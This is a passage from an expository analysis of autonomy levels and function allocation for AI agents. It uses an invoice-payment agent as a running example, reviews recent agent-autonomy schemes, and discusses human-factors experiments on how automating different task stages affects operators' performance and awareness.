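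The task force had seen the effects of such trade-offs. Planners expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support one patrol. The Predator, an armed reconnaissance drone, collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. An autonomy level for the aircraft would have been the same whether or not it needed these people.

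David Woods, a member of the task force, and Dekker had argued ten years earlier that function allocation rests on a mistake. The framework still begins by allocating functions explicitly between human and computer, but to address their objection, it also covers coordination between ranks and the side effects of each choice. A designer therefore has to write three analyses instead of giving a one-digit level. The task force offered the framework as a starting point for the department to refine, and its report contains no trial of it.

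### The driving levels as a compressed allocation

Cars have the most familiar autonomy levels. SAE International, an engineering association that sets vehicle standards, defines six, from no automation to full automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the six before adapting them to AI agents. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the levels differ in who is responsible for the driving tasks, who provides the fallback when something goes wrong, and how limited the operating conditions are. If the driving tasks are divided into controlling the car and watching the road, the scale is a function allocation with four columns.

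| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver | Limited |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
| 5 | Car | Car | Car | Unlimited |

From level 1 upwards, each step changes only one column, so anyone who knows the level can fill in the whole row. When a car is driving at level 3, for example, the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over.

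The level number doesn't specify a system's operating limits. A shuttle that circles a fenced campus at walking pace and a taxi that drives itself through most of a city can both be level 4. To find out whether a car can drive in snow, a passenger has to read its operating conditions.

A single scale also leaves out some ways of dividing work between people and machines. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the driver drives while the car monitors for collisions and brakes if the driver does not. SAE puts this at level 0 because the car intervenes only for a moment. Fitts and his colleagues recommended this arrangement in 1951, when they advised that machines should monitor people. But SAE's scale measures how far the car has replaced the driver, so two cars can both be at level 0 when only one has emergency braking, a function that saves lives.

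Autonomy levels work reasonably well for cars because the driving functions build on one another. A car that can't watch the road can't safely provide its own fallback, so few designers would want that combination. An invoice agent's functions are more independent. It can plan, pay, or write to suppliers without doing the other two.

### When one number can stand for a profile

Suppose the company describes its agent by four functions (planning, paying, verification and communication) and gives each a setting from 0 to 3. At 0 the clerk does the work, at 1 the agent makes suggestions, at 2 the agent does the work subject to the clerk's approval, and at 3 it does the work alone. Because the settings are independent, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible profiles, each a list of four settings.

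One profile is clearly more autonomous than another if it is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. For example, (2, 2, 1, 3) is clearly more autonomous than (2, 1, 1, 3), because the only difference is more freedom to pay. Two different profiles are not comparable if neither is clearly more autonomous than the other, as with (3, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3, 0), where each is higher on two functions.

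The simplest way to turn a profile into a level is to add up its settings. The totals run from 0 to 12, so 256 profiles share 13 numbers. The most common total is 6, which 44 profiles share. There are 84 ways to split 6 points among four functions, but 40 of them give some function more than the maximum of 3. None of the 44 profiles is clearly more autonomous than another, because it would then have a higher total.

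The other totals have the same problem on a smaller scale, and pairs with different totals often aren't comparable either. For a single function, 10 of the 16 ordered pairs of settings have a second setting at least as high as the first. For four functions, that gives 10⁴ = 10,000 ordered pairs of profiles in which the second is at least as high on every function. Subtracting the 256 pairs of a profile with itself leaves 9,744 comparable pairs out of 32,640, or about 30%.

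Replacing addition with another formula would not solve this. Any single number either ranks one profile above another or ties them. If the profiles are not comparable, both results are misleading, because a ranking implies an order that doesn't exist and a tie makes different arrangements look the same. A single number preserves the ordering exactly only when all the profiles in use are comparable with one another. At most 13 of the 256 can be, because when they are arranged from lowest to highest, each step adds at least one point to the total, which can't exceed 12.

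The loss has practical consequences. These two arrangements have the same total:

| | Planning | Paying | Verification | Communication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Agent B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Agent A sets the payment schedule and writes to suppliers without review, but the clerk makes every transfer and checks the bank statement. Agent A may promise a supplier money the company doesn't have, or annoy one with a badly worded reminder, but it can't send money to anyone. Agent B has no say in the schedule and never writes to suppliers, but it makes the transfers and checks them itself, so it could misread an account number and send money to a stranger without anyone noticing. If the company lets agent A suggest corrections to the bank reconciliation, agent A's total rises to 7 and it ranks above agent B, even though agent B can empty the account.

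A defender of levels could reply that paying should count for more. Such a weighting may be sensible, but the reader of the final number can't see it. A company that fears losing money might count paying three times, which would give agent B a score of 12 and leave agent A at 6. A law firm that fears leaks of confidential information might count communication three times instead, which would swap the two scores.

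Real agents show the same pattern. Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, by reading their code. Three researchers gave each application a lower, middle or higher score on five attributes: the actions it can take, its environment, how its agents interact, how it involves humans, and how well people can observe it. In 25 of the 45 possible pairs, each application scores higher than the other on at least one attribute. In 18 pairs, one application scores higher on some attributes and lower on none, and the remaining two pairs have identical scores. GPT-Academic, for instance, always consults the user but puts no limit on how long its agents interact with each other, while Composio never consults the user but has its agents interact in a fixed order.

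The scores are rough. The three raters' agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on actions, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Better scoring might change some of the 25 pairs but is unlikely to remove most of them.

Shneiderman, in the 2020 article that also quoted Sheridan's complaint, suggested using two dimensions, human control and computer automation. He rejected the implication of a one-dimensional scale that more of one means less of the other. Digital cameras, for example, set focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer still chooses the picture and can override the settings. An invoice agent could likewise read and schedule everything while the clerk can see, change or stop any payment. Using two dimensions corrects a mistake in the older scales and gives designers a better aim than raising the level of automation, but it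 still doesn't show which functions the clerk controls. Preserving the whole ordering of the 256 profiles takes all four numbers that make up a profile, one for each function.

### Placing the invoice agent in five recent schemes

Researchers have nevertheless proposed several new sets of levels for AI agents. These do not all rank the same thing, so "Level 3" means little without the name of the scheme. Lassiter and Bent distinguish scales based on the agent's performance, on its role, and on the user's role. Schemes also use the same words differently. "Consultant" describes the AI at the second level of a scheme by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, but the user at the third level of the scheme by Feng and colleagues. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, use "autonomy" to mean how well an agent performs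 as tasks become more complex, which they measure separately for different fields and skills.

Feng and colleagues rank the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. For each role, they specify controls the agent must have. A collaborator can take over the work and hand it back. A consultant needs a way to give detailed feedback, and an approver needs a way to set the conditions under which the agent requests approval. An observer gets activity logs and an emergency off switch. This list may be the most useful part of the scheme for oversight, because developers can see from it what to build.

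Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels into a scale from A.0 to A.5, which rises as the agent does more without its principal, the person or system it acts for. They also rate an agent's efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals, and its generality, and they call the four ratings together an "agentic profile". Their examples show why the extra ratings are necessary. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools, both rate A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo, which can only place stones on a simulated board, rates 1 for efficacy, while Claude, which could operate a computer, rates 3. However, each rating covers the whole agent, so an agentic profile has no entry for who checks the work.

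The Allowed Autonomy Level is the permission scale that Zheng and colleagues use at ExxonMobil. Its five ranks are nicknamed for the human's part: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off. The system's capability rating sets the highest rank it can be given, and reviewers then choose a rank at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest rank, the developers must redesign the system. One system helps oil engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks at the third rank, but the company limits it to the second, giving advice, because a wrong choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down the well.

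Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use two scales. They take their five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues and add five levels of agency, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect:

1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
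4. It can make changes that are cheap to reverse, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to reverse, such as payments.

They argue that the two scales constrain each other, because an agent with less supervision has fewer people to catch its mistakes and should therefore have less reach. They present this as a qualitative guide and have not measured it. In one of their examples, a public-sector agent can change autonomy level from one document to the next. It sorts incoming documents and sends each one to the responsible office by email. It runs at level 5 when it is confident, but drops to level 4 when it is not and sends the document to an expert first.

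Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a profile in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*. They list four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller tasks, starting new tasks, and changing how the team works together. They then define five levels according to which kinds of authority an agent has.

| Level | Carry out | Break down | Start | Change the team |
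|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, passive tool | No | No | No | No |
| AL1, suggestive assistant | No, only suggests | No | No | No |
| AL2, delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No |
| AL3, proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AL4, autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four yes-or-no entries allow 16 combinations, but the levels use only four. The second and third columns always change together, so no level fits an agent that may plan its own steps but must wait for an order to start. Hasan and colleagues call the four kinds of authority a complete and non-redundant description, which is hard to accept when two columns are identical and none covers verification. They are more convincing when they treat autonomy as a property of the situation. In the software tool they analyse, two agents only give suggestions while the team writes requirements (AL1), but produce their own rankings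 when the team sets priorities (AL2).

The invoice agent from the first section, which needs approval for its transfers but not for its messages, has a plausible place in every scheme and a clean fit in none:

| Scheme | Closest level | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4, approver | The clerk edits the schedule, as a collaborator would (2), and has no part in the messages (5) |
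| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3, intermediate | Nobody oversees the messages or the checks, as at A.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3, eyes on | The schedule is a recommendation (A2), and unreviewed messages resemble A4 |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy 4, agency 5 | For messages, autonomy is 5 and agency depends on how hard it is to take back a promise |
| Hasan and colleagues | AL3, proactive actor | The agent may start a message but not a payment, and the clerk can overrule its plan |

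In most of these rows, payments decide the closest level because they are what people worry about, so the level doesn't show that messages go unreviewed. If the company instead let the most independent function set the level, the agent would be at or near the top of most scales, and the level would no longer show that a person approves every transfer.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a simpler scale with four steps, which Lassiter and Bent also reproduce. On this scale, the invoice agent has "low-action autonomy" when it pays, because it needs approval, and "high-action autonomy" when it writes to suppliers, because no human is involved. The average of the two would be "medium-action autonomy", where the agent acts unless a human stops it, but the invoice agent doesn't work that way in either function.

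### What a level is still good for

Levels can still be useful. Zheng and colleagues chose a small number of them because their reviewers include lawyers and risk specialists as well as engineers, and they warn that people will apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. They also avoid tying the levels to particular models, so that the definitions don't go out of date with each new release. Their evidence comes from one company's experience, and they haven't yet studied how much level assignments vary between applications. But the AutoGen scores suggest that their concern about complexity is justified. The raters agreed fairly well on how agents interact (0.67) and poorly on what actions an application could take (0.30), and each extra entry in a profile gives reviewers something else to disagree about. A single level might only hide that disagreement, though, because whoever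 assigns it still has to judge what the agent can do.

Levels are also convenient for law, because legislators need a threshold at which a duty starts to apply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that regulation of self-driving vehicles has typically used one scale and adjusted its guidance to the level. They suggest a similar approach for agents, with periodic review at A.1 and continuous monitoring with a means of override at A.4. The threshold between driving levels 2 and 3 is a good place for a legal line because it marks a change in one function, watching the road, which the driver no longer has to do at level 3.

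Feng and colleagues give one reason why a threshold is harder to set for agents. Some AI companies' safety policies treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. A level 5 agent might meet that threshold while a level 4 agent does not, because the level 4 agent needs a user's approval. But if one click is enough to let the level 4 agent earn money too, the risks are similar. A legislator could solve this problem by attaching the duty to a function, such as by requiring a log from any agent that can make payments. That rule is as short as one about levels, and a developer couldn't avoid it by adding an approval step.

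Feng and colleagues propose another use for levels, the autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent can operate given its model, tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a reasoned argument that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment would require a renewal. Other developers could check the certificate before connecting their agents to this one, since a team made up entirely of level 1 agents, for instance, would just wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer or audit.

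A certificate avoids part of the mathematical problem because it states a ceiling. "No function of this agent operates above level 3" usefully describes many different profiles without ranking them. But the most independent function sets the ceiling. The invoice agent would need a level 5 certificate because of its messages, and a buyer would not learn from it that payments require approval. A separate ceiling for payments would make the certificate more informative and only slightly longer.

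Another problem is that the test Feng and colleagues sketch measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to capability, although their scheme treats autonomy as a design decision. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent reaches a required success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the level. A weak agent that never asks for help could fail the first round and receive a low level, even though it would run unsupervised in use. The certificate is still a proposal, so the test can be changed.

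The safest use of a level is as a name for a profile that somebody has already chosen. Suppose the company allows its agents only three profiles, in the same order of functions as before:

| Name | Planning | Paying | Verification | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each profile is at least as high as the one above it on every function, so the numbers rank the three correctly. A manager can say "this agent is at level 2" in a meeting, and an auditor can look up exactly what that permits. The company decides on the functions first and uses the number to save time afterwards.

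This works only while people keep to the list. If the manager lets a level 1 agent write to suppliers without review, its profile becomes (1, 0, 0, 3). It has more freedom than a level 3 agent in communication and less in everything else, so none of the three names fits. The company should label the agent "custom" and show its settings, because people who see "level 1" could wrongly assume that someone reviews its letters before they are sent.

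## Experiments on which stage is automated

A company that writes its own allocation profile has to guess how each setting will affect the person who oversees the agent. Since the 1990s, human factors researchers have tested such guesses by automating different parts of one task and measuring how people perform, both while the automation works and after it fails. Participants in the experiments below cleared boxes from a screen, flew simulated aircraft or ran a simulated nuclear reactor; none of the experiments involved an AI agent.

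### Clearing boxes from a screen

One laboratory experiment separated the functions unusually finely. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a task into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each function could belong to the human, the computer or both. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, lists the ten combinations:

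| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
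| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The table lists ten ways to divide functions between the human and the computer, numbered as levels, but three of the steps between adjacent levels don't clearly increase automation. In each, the computer gains a larger role in one function and a smaller role in another. From level 7 to level 8, it takes over selection but has to share the job of generating options. The tradeoff is between implementation and generation for levels 3 and 4, and between selection and generation for levels 6 and 7.

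Thirty university students did the task, in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved toward the centre of a screen at different speeds. A student earned a reward for eliminating a box and was penalised when one reached the centre. A partly eliminated box earned nothing. Nobody could eliminate every box in time, so the students needed a strategy for choosing which to let go.

There were four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times at random moments and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the display froze three times while the student answered questions that tested situation awareness.

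While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped to carry out their decisions but left the strategy to them. Endsley and Kaber found that performance was worse when student and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating selection made little difference to performance. But students let the fewest boxes reach the centre at levels 7 and 8, so the best profile depends on whether the designer cares more about completing many tasks or missing few.

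The order changed again when the automation failed, and level 3, which had been among the best settings in normal running, was now among the worst. Students who had worked at level 3 or level 8 took longer to regain control, and then dealt with fewer boxes. At both levels they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think this drew their attention to future work and away from what the system was doing at the time.

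A clerk who approves a weekly batch of forty payments works much like a student at level 3. If the bank connection fails after the twelfth payment, the clerk may already be thinking about something else.

In this experiment, awareness was higher at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer selects alone or jointly, but only on questions about what the situation meant, such as which boxes had priority. Many designers would expect awareness to fall as the computer takes over more decisions. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students with fewer decisions to make had more time to take in the display. But these students had no other task, and a clerk with a free hour would probably answer supplier complaints instead of studying the payment screen.

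In this experiment, the student and the computer shared monitoring at eight of the ten levels, so it is almost impossible to tell what difference monitoring made, which is an important gap for anyone interested in oversight. There was also nothing to verify, since the result was simply whether a box disappeared.

### Eighteen experiments on one scale

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published with another colleague in 2014. It was meant to test the lumberjack effect, the prediction that more automation helps more while it is correct and hurts more when it fails. Wickens (2021) explains the name in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk given at NASA, by comparing automation to a tree, which does more damage when it falls the taller it stood.

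To combine 18 different tasks, the researchers needed a common measure of how much each system automated. They used the degree of automation, which is higher if a system automates the same stage more fully, a later stage equally fully, or a later stage more fully. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by this measure, with manual work at the bottom. Then they ranked the same conditions by outcome, and gave two conditions a tied rank unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

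They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of conditions has the same order in both, −1 when every pair is reversed, and 0 when there is no consistent relation. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people perform significantly better at the highest than at the other two, which tie. Two of the three pairs have the same order in both rankings, and the third is tied in one. The formula accounts for the tie by dividing by √(3 × 2) instead of 3, so tau is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

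Tau measures how consistently the outcome follows the degree of automation and contains no information about the size of the difference. An experiment with two conditions scores 1 whether the automation saved a second or an hour, provided the difference was significant. These were the averages:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | Performance improves |
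| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Workload tends to fall |
| Performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Performance gets worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Awareness falls |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. The awareness result barely reached statistical significance, the workload result narrowly missed it, and individual experiments had conflicting results on both. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two, including Endsley and Kaber's.

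The most interesting result for someone allocating functions comes from six experiments that compared systems on either side of the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. The average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, so the trade-off looked much steeper. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose the actions themselves understand the situation better and can take over when they have to. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. However, the figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. This is weak evidence for a design rule, but a good reason to run more experiments at this boundary.

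*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) provides some supporting evidence from routine operation in a simulated weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots tracked more accurately with automation than without it, and they responded faster on a monitoring task when automation was partial rather than full.

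The invoice agent crosses the same boundary when it moves from matching invoices with orders to deciding which invoices to pay. The meta-analysis's findings suggest that a company that might have to work without its agent for a week should have the agent match the invoices and the clerk draw up the payment schedule.

### What the single scale hides

The degree of automation is a single scale, and it has the same weakness as an autonomy level. The three rules can't rank a system that analyses information fully but leaves the choice to a person against one that gives modest help with both analysis and choice. The researchers acknowledged this and said that none of the 18 experiments made such a comparison, although levels 3 and 4 in Endsley and Kaber's table look like one. Under the second rule, a system that only chooses actions also counts as more automated than one that only gathers information,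 although each does something the other does not. A comparison of profiles wouldn't include that judgment.

A ranking of this kind can hide an effect, as it does for Endsley and Kaber's experiment. In the meta-analysis, the experiment's tau for performance after a breakdown is 0.03, which looks like no effect, yet students recovered worse after working at levels 3 and 8. Both levels let students queue work in advance, but they are far apart on the scale, so a test for a steady trend from low to high automation doesn't detect the problem. The table of functions points to queueing as the likely cause, but a designer who read only the tau would conclude that performance after a breakdown needed no attention.

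The scale was a reasonable tool, since there was no other way to put a route planner for drones and an aid for air traffic controllers in the same analysis. Its use also doesn't count against allocation by function, because the boundary result is about who performs a particular function. But advocates of allocation by function often hope to find a mix of settings that keeps the routine gains and avoids the losses after a failure. The meta-analysis cast doubt on whether such a mix exists. It concluded that an allocation can serve either routine performance and workload or awareness and manual skill, and found no degree of automation below which the gains come without the losses. Its method couldn't have detected such a mix, though, because it left out every pair of systems that the three rules can't rank.

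### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning count only four of the 18 experiments as including participants other than students. More automation was associated with better routine performance in one of the four, worse performance in another, and no difference in the other two. Three of the four measured awareness, and none found a loss. Most of the samples were small, but Jamieson and Skraaning saw no sign in these experiments that the lumberjack effect occurs in complex work.

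*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) re-examined four older experiments from the Norwegian institute where Skraaning works, which studies operators in realistic simulators of nuclear power plants. In one, from 2009, automation started up a simulated plant from cold to half power while operators watched and helped when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data, videos and simulator logs for moments when operators had lost track of what the plant was doing. They identified 17 probable cases for experts to examine, but concluded that the losses they had expected were absent.

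A French simulator experiment from 2002 tested software that automates written operating procedures. Work was more efficient with automated procedures while everything functioned, but the degree of automation had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. The experiment therefore found the benefit that the lumberjack effect predicts in routine operation, but not the harm it predicts after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning list good reasons for caution: most participants were engineers without an operator's licence, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they didn't have to use the software.

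The fullest test was a second procedure experiment from 2002. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) analysed it as a direct test of the lumberjack effect. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant's behaviour. A computerised system guided them through a procedure for testing the pressure relief valves. Each crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedure.

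Every scenario contained the same kind of fault. For about half an hour, the crew tested the relief system by opening and closing its 16 pilot valves. One relief valve then stuck open. The procedure system couldn't continue because the plant had not reached the state the next step required. The crew was supposed to find another valve that would close off the leak. Two later events made the stuck valve matter again: a separate disturbance, such as an electrical failure or a leak elsewhere, and finally an automatic shutdown of the reactor.

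The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation should have a lighter workload, know less about the plant and handle the fault worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with more automation, and the effect was large. They concluded that evidence from simple tasks doesn't justify predictions about complex ones.

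### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues welcomed an experiment with professionals but rejected its conclusion. Their most basic objection is that the automation did not fail. The lumberjack effect concerns automation that stops working or gives bad advice, but in this experiment a valve in the plant stuck while the procedure software worked as designed. Software that helps people manage faults might well help more when it does more, as long as the software itself works. On their reading, the lumberjack effect would predict this result, and the experiment did not test the situation where the effect predicts harm.

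They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance. Without that measure, it cannot show whether crews gave up one side of the trade-off for the other. The French experiment measured both sides and found only the gain, but its participants and small sample make it a poor substitute.

The awareness score came from a questionnaire after each scenario, in which operators rated how important various plant measurements had been. The researchers counted how often each operator agreed with experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A good score might also reflect general knowledge of the plant. This is a serious problem for a result that contradicts the prediction, because the usual method, which Endsley and Kaber used with their students, asks about the state of the system during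 the task.

Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire on the grounds that it responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. They later added that the stuck valve kept returning throughout the scenario, so operators weren't recalling one distant event. This makes it more believable that the questionnaire measured something real, but it doesn't show that operators with more automation knew the valve's position sooner.

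The operators' opinions suggested the opposite. As the automation increased, they reported more trouble cooperating with it and more difficulties from being out of the loop, meaning cut off from direct control. Both effects were clearly significant, and Wickens and colleagues accused the experimenters of giving them too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that people may dislike automation because it is new, and that the lumberjack effect does not include any prediction about opinions. That is true, but a professional who feels cut off from the plant may be noticing a risk that four scenarios were too few to reveal.

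Finally, with only eight crews, the experiment could easily miss a real difference in how they handle a fault if crews differ a lot from one another. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their response to the five criticisms. They had rerun the analysis with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which raised its statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size) to 0.94, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. This is their strongest reply, but it doesn't resolve the objection that the automation itself never failed, because the added scenarios also used valve faults. A crew that has already dealt with one stuck valve is also more likely to look for another.

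The experiment is good evidence that automating a procedure need not make professionals worse at handling a plant fault, but it provides little evidence about what the same crews would do if the software skipped a step.

### What counts as a failure of automation

The argument over the valve led the two experimenters to question the term itself. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that definitions of automation failure are often too narrow or too broad to test predictions about people. They reviewed three aviation events that don't fit the narrow definition, and proposed a taxonomy. As van Paassen and colleagues (2024) summarise it, there are three categories of trouble that automation causes for people, beginning with elementary failures, in which one component of the automation breaks down. Here are all three, applied to the invoice agent:

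| Category | What happens | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | An isolated part of the automation stops or malfunctions | The agent's server goes down and no payments leave |
| Systemic failure | The automation runs, but something it depends on is wrong | The agent pays from a supplier list that is a month out of date |
| Interaction breakdown | The design doesn't suit the people who use it | The agent stops asking about small invoices and the clerk doesn't know |

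In this scheme, the stuck valve was a systemic failure, because the procedure system worked but couldn't continue with the plant in the wrong state. So Jamieson and Skraaning can say they tested a failure of automation, while Wickens and colleagues can say it wasn't the kind that the lumberjack effect describes. The categories can also overlap. An agent's rule about small invoices could go in any row if it is a programming mistake that nobody can see on the screen.

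The taxonomy matters for allocation because the best person to catch a problem differs from row to row. Anyone in the company will notice that a server is down, but only someone who knows about the supplier's new account will notice the old one, and the clerk's supervisor may be the first to see that approval requests have dropped. An experiment that just switches the automation off covers only the first row.

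Later work on nuclear procedures hasn't settled the dispute. Hall and colleagues (2023) tested computer-based procedures with different amounts of digital support and found their predictions only partly correct. They saw some benefit from procedures that displayed plant indicators but had no built-in controls. This modest result fits the idea that help with information is safer than help with action, but it doesn't show what happens when the procedure software is wrong.

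### Do level models help designers at all?

Both sides of the nuclear dispute had already argued about whether models that predict human performance from levels and stages of automation are useful to designers. In 2018 David Kaber, who had run the box-clearing experiment with Endsley, published a critical review of these models. Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber found the results of individual experiments inconsistent and the models imprecise. He still wanted to keep the models because they were handy and designers had nothing better, but he called for more finely divided ones based on better data.

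Jamieson and Skraaning thought this set too high a bar for giving up an idea. They wrote that researchers had worked on levels of automation for 65 years without producing reliable predictions for complex work. They suspected that the concept was at fault and that finer divisions would not repair it. They cited a working group on flight automation that had looked at how airlines used explicit levels. Several airlines had begun with a strict hierarchy but abandoned it after some experience, because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in combinations that don't fit a single ranking. The airlines then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose committee had spent several meetings on level models asked whether anyone present found them useful, and no one did.

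Data from one of the simulator studies support the same complaint. For an experiment in 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm these labels from records of the plant's automatic devices. They measured how often the devices acted, how long they were active and how often operators replaced them by hand, then combined these measures in different ways. Depending on the formula, almost any scenario could be rated as highly automated.

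Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the models, arguing that the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about design if researchers simplify it in some respects and elaborate it in others. This argument has some merit, since a simple rule such as "be careful when the machine starts choosing actions" is easier to use than a full profile, and a designer can treat it as a warning without expecting a precise forecast.

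The airline example favours allocation by function over a single level, because the airlines kept the features separate and dropped only the ladder. But Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism also applies to allocation by function. If designers use a separate scale for each stage or function, and also let the settings depend on the circumstances, they may describe each system accurately but have no general predictions to apply to the next one. Jamieson and Skraaning also listed questions from their own design work that no scale had helped them answer, including whether operators should deal with many small automated agents or with one that speaks for all of them, and whether one crew member should talk to the automation or everyone should hear the conversation. A company that runs several AI agents faces both questions, and an allocation profile with one column for "the human" doesn't help with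 the second.

### Applying the results to AI agents

An AI agent seldom fails the way the automation in these experiments did. When the box-clearing software stopped, the student had to take over, and the researchers measured how quickly and how well. When the invoice agent misreads an account number, it carries on, and the payment looks like all the others, so the clerk has to notice the error before they can take over. Some of the 18 experiments involved wrong advice, but the meta-analysis counted following it as a loss of awareness and measured failure performance only in complete breakdowns. The average of −0.34 therefore doesn't directly indicate how many misread invoices a clerk would catch.

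Taking over is also a different job, because a student could look at the screen and start eliminating boxes, while a programmer who takes over from an agent after thirty rounds of edits first has to find out what it changed and why. Some of those changes may depend on a mistake made in round two. Having been out of the loop could easily do more harm in this work than in any task in the meta-analysis, but these experiments can't show how much more.

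The boundary between analysis and action is also harder to apply. A procedure system might cross it once per step, at a point the designer can mark in advance, but a programming agent crosses it every time it decides which file to open. A person who made all those decisions would be doing most of the work. A company could instead apply the boundary only to choices with lasting consequences, such as which formula in the payroll software to change. That is a reasonable extension of the 2014 recommendation, but none of the experiments tested it.

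The methods of these experiments apply to AI agents better than their numerical results do. Endsley and Kaber's results would have looked very different if they had measured only how many boxes students cleared while the automation worked, which is roughly what a company measures when it counts the invoices its agent handles per day. A company could instead compare an arrangement in which the agent matches invoices and the clerk picks which to pay with one in which the agent picks and the clerk approves. It would need to plant some wrong account numbers among the invoices, let the supplier list go out of date and take the agent offline for a morning. It should record the results for each of these problems separately, because a clerk who copes well with the outage may still approve every wrong account number.

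## Experiments in which the allocation changes during the task

A company can change its allocation profile during the day. Its invoice agent might check its own payments most of the time but hand the checking back to the clerk for an hour each morning. Engineers call this adaptive automation if the system starts the change and adaptable automation if the user does. Designers hope either kind will relieve people when they are busy without letting them lose track of the work. The 2014 meta-analysis cast doubt on whether any fixed allocation could do both. Researchers have tested adaptive and adaptable automation mostly with simulated cockpits and air traffic control.

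### Triggers, functions and authority

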